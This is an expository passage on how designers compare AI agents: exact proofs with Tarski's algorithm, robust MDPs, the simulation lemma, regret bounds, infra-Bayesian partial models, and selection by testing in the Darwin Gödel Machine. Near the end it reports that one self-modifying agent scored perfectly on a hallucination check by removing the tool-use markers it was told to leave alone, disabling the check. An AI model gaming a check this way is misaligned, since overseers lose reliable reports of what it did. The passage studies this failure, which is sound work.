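Driving slowly is better whenever q is below about 0.589. Suppose q is 0.9 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2. An exact planner drives fast with model 1 and slowly with model 2. If the axioms imply that the real q is between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent built from model 2 is better by at least 0.12 points in every environment that satisfies them. Bounding each agent's value separately would not prove this, because the fast robot's value can be as high as 8.59 and the slow robot's as low as 8.22.

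The environments that fit the axioms form an uncertainty set. In a finite Markov decision process, the value of a policy is always a ratio of two polynomials in the unknown probabilities, as it is here. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers written with polynomials, inequalities and "for all". If polynomial inequalities describe the uncertainty set, the algorithm can decide whether one agent is better than another in every environment in the set. It always stops with a yes or a no, so every true comparison in this restricted setting has a proof. But its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities.

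For larger problems, planners usually compute only each agent's worst case. They use a robust Markov decision process, in which the Bellman update takes the lowest average that the uncertainty set allows. With q between 0.1 and 0.5, this gives 6.79 for the fast robot and 8.22 for the slow one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that such a process is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities from the set at every step. The method is fast if the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in the others, but it compares only the agents' guarantees.

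The designer doesn't have to list the states by hand. In *World-Modeling vs. World-Axiomatizing*, McAllester (1999) presents an algorithm that takes a robot's control program and a world model, both in a high-level programming language, and computes the robot's exact average reward over an endless run. For the robot with the workshop and q = 0.5, this average is the share of days on the road times the daily reward. The fast robot is on the road for 5/6 of all days and averages 0.833 points, while the slow one is there for 96% of days and averages 0.865. (No algorithm can do this for every program with unlimited memory, since it would solve the halting problem.)

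McAllester argues, plausibly, that modelling the world is more natural than writing axioms about it. But the algorithm only computes how well a robot does in the model, so proving a comparison still requires an axiom that connects the model to the real environment.

### From errors in a model to lost reward

One possible connection is a limit on the model's error. Suppose that ν has the same states and rewards as μ but slightly wrong transition probabilities, and that for each state and action the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most 0.01. If the probability of a repair is 0.585 in μ and 0.59 in ν, the total reaches this limit, because the probability of another day in the workshop is also off by 0.005.

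With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 10. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the model has shifted a total probability of at most 0.005 from some next states to others. In the worst case, it shifts this amount from a state worth 0 to one worth 10, which changes the average value of the next state by 0.05.

Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between a policy's value in μ and its value in ν. At any state, the wrong probabilities for the next step contribute at most 0.05 to the difference, and everything after that step contributes at most D. Both parts lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them:

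D ≤ 0.9 × (0.05 + D)

Subtracting 0.9D from both sides leaves 0.1D ≤ 0.045, so D is at most 0.45. This result is known as the simulation lemma. For a summed error of ε, the general limit is

D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

It also limits how far an exact planner's policy can fall short of the best one. The model may undervalue the best policy by up to 0.45 and overvalue the planner's policy by up to 0.45. Since the planner chooses the policy with the highest value in the model, that policy's real value is at most 0.9 below that of the best policy.

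These bounds loosen quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99 and the same error, two values can differ by up to 49.5 out of 100 and the planner can lose up to 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. It also requires the error to be small in every state, including unvisited ones.

The lemma gives only an upper limit on each agent's loss, so a smaller limit for one model does not prove that its agent is better. Suppose the real q is 0.585, just below the point where fast and slow driving are equally good. A model with q = 0.59 has a summed error of 0.01, so its agent loses at most 0.9 points. A model with q = 0.56 has a summed error of 0.05, so its agent may lose up to 4.5 points. But the first agent drives fast and loses 0.005 points, while the second drives slowly and loses nothing.

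It can still produce a proved comparison if the designer has a third model to use as a referee. This could be a detailed simulator that is too slow for either robot to plan with. If the axioms guarantee that the simulator's summed error is at most 0.01, then for any two policies

V(π₁, μ) − V(π₂, μ) ≥ V(π₁, ν) − V(π₂, ν) − 0.9

If agent 1 is 2 points ahead in the simulator, it is at least 1.1 points ahead in the real environment, no matter how inaccurate the two models that the agents use for planning are.

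### Guarantees for a whole class of environments

The designer can build an agent that learns which model is right instead of choosing one in advance. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. A regret bound is an upper limit on this loss for every environment in some class. Typical bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds T. If the bound is 10√T, the agent loses an average of at most 0.1 points per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million.

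*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if there are policies whose average regret shrinks to zero in each of them as the agent's horizon grows. The simplest learnable classes consist of bandits, environments in which each result depends only on the action just taken. An agent can learn such a class by playing the action with the best average result so far and trying the others less and less often. A class that contains traps may not be learnable, because a first move that leads to permanently high reward in one environment may lead to permanently low reward in another.

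Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, argues that theorists should judge agents by guarantees such as regret bounds. We can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside, but we can say what they should achieve, and a regret bound states this without prescribing a method. It also covers each environment in the class separately, unlike a guarantee about the average over a prior. Kosoy doubts that formal logic helps an agent act well, but environment models remain useful, and the algorithms for which she proves regret bounds use them.

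A regret bound gives the designer part of what she wanted from a proved comparison. If μ is in the class and the learner's regret is at most R, then for every model ν

V(learner, μ) ≥ V(B(ν), μ) − R

The learner is at most R points worse than the agent built from any model, including models not yet proposed. But the bound doesn't show which of two learners is better, and it is of little use for a robot that will make only ten trips.

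The guarantee also requires the real environment to be in the class. Suppose a robot loses 1 point whenever it honks. It honks every day until a nearby lamp stops strictly alternating between red and green, then never honks again. If the class contains only lamps whose flashes are independent with fixed odds, the robot honks about twice on average, so its regret is tiny in every environment in the class. Next to a lamp designed to alternate, it honks every day forever. The essay uses a similar policy to show that low regret within a class guarantees nothing outside it. A larger class could include the alternating lamp but would leave out some other pattern.

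### Models that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian theory addresses this problem with models that describe only part of the environment. For each action, a model gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The actual distribution can be any in the set, and it can change every round and depend on what the agent did before. In one of their examples, a household robot can use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but its model only sets bounds on what people might do.

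An action's value under such a model is the lowest expected reward that the set allows, and regret is measured against the action with the highest value. If a model specifies only that a detour always earns at least 0.5 points, and this is true, an agent with low regret will average at least about 0.5 points, whatever else happens in the town. Several models can be true at once, and the agent then averages at least about the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

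This rules out some of the failures that ordinary regret bounds allow. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for each red flash, and the lamp is red on days whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square above 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). No model with finitely many states predicts this pattern, but a partial model can specify that the lamp is green on every fourth and every ninth day and leave the other days open. A malicious opponent bound by this rule could show red on two thirds of all days. If it followed the square-free pattern instead, it would show red on about 61% of days and give up about 0.12 points per day, but it would gain 1 point per day if the pattern made the robot honk. A robot with low regret under this model therefore can't have that weakness.

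Finding such an agent can take a lot of computation. For a robot that repeats a fixed-length task T times, Appel and Kosoy improve an earlier bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T, but their algorithm is not efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the special case where actions and outcomes are points in balls, the reward is linear, and each model is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy.

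A simpler version of Kosoy and Pathak's learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average doesn't fit the learner's current set of possible outcomes, the learner enlarges that set. For the next block, it picks an action with no known possible outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Its regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds before constant factors. The full version's regret grows as √T, or 1,000 for the same number of rounds, and no learner can improve on that by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard.

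Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built and tested a simple infra-Bayesian agent. The agent chose between two levers that gave 1 point with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst case.

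| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beat only the Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and its caution made it perform worse in mostly safe worlds. It handles only problems without states, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds.

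*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees currently provable in the theory "pretty weak". A bound on worst-case regret hardly restricts what the agent does after events that a malicious opponent would never allow. In the essay's example, an agent has learned that a stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops, the agent finds a coin, and none of its models can explain so much good luck. The bound no longer restricts what the agent does, so it could touch the stove.

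One could add models in which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss, but the average has to be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, long enough runs of bad luck can refute every such model. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent might have to spend half its life testing the model, and the class is no longer learnable. This seems a serious objection, although the essay still presents the theory as an improvement on classical regret bounds.

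### Selection by testing

Designers can also compare two agents by running both, without proving anything about them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a programming agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. Nobody can derive which will happen from known axioms, but a few hours of trials can show it.

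The strongest argument for testing is that the number of trials needed does not depend on how complicated the agent is. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 1,060 independent trials are enough to put the measured average within 0.05 of the true one with 99% probability. The same number is enough for a ten-line program or a neural network with a trillion parameters, whereas a proof about the network might have to deal with every parameter. Trials in the real environment also require no description of it.

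The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies this idea to programs that rewrite themselves. It starts with one programming agent, which consists of a fixed language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick a parent from the archive of earlier agents, favouring high scores and few offspring.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose an improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
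3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more tasks if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench score was 39% when the first agent wrote all the new versions, and 23% when the system kept only the latest working agent.

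The archive helped because some useful changes lowered the score at first. Two such changes occurred in the lineage of the best agent. A designer who accepted only changes that were provably better right away would have rejected both.

A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and only about half of the new agents could still edit code. With other language models, the best agent from the SWE-bench run kept a large advantage on SWE-bench, but the best agent from the Polyglot run gained only about one point on Polyglot. That gain is weak evidence that the improvements carry over, although Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence. The experiment also provides little evidence about environment models, because the DGM changed only the code around a fixed language model.

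In one run, the researchers asked the DGM to fix the language model's tendency to sometimes claim it had used a tool when it hadn't. The code added special markers to records of real tool use, and the check counted any markers in the model's own text as a sign of a false claim. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. Its instructions had told it to leave the markers alone.

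Proof has the same weakness as testing, because both methods optimise whatever objective the designer writes down. A Gödel machine with that same score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers was an improvement.

Later systems still rely on tests but search for improvements differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also takes later improvements into account. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. In the DGM, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed.

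### What tests leave open

A thousand trials without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of 0.3%, since a robot with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing them all safely. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the designer would need about three million trials, which she can't run if an accident would destroy the robot or kill someone.

More trials do not help with situations that never come up in the tests. The honking robot would pass almost any test with randomly flashing lamps, because an alternating pattern lasts for 20 flashes less than once in 500,000 runs. Anyone who read its code could prove in a few lines that it honks at an alternating lamp. Test scores can predict future performance only if the future resembles the tests, which is an assumption about the environment, just like an axiom.

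A designer can also combine the two methods by testing the environment instead of the agents. Suppose the workshop has records of 500 nights, and the mechanics finished a repair on 30% of them. If the nights are independent and the workshop doesn't change, q lies between 0.23 and 0.37 with 99% confidence. The designer can then use the equations for the two robots to conclude, with the same confidence, that the slow one is better, without running either robot.
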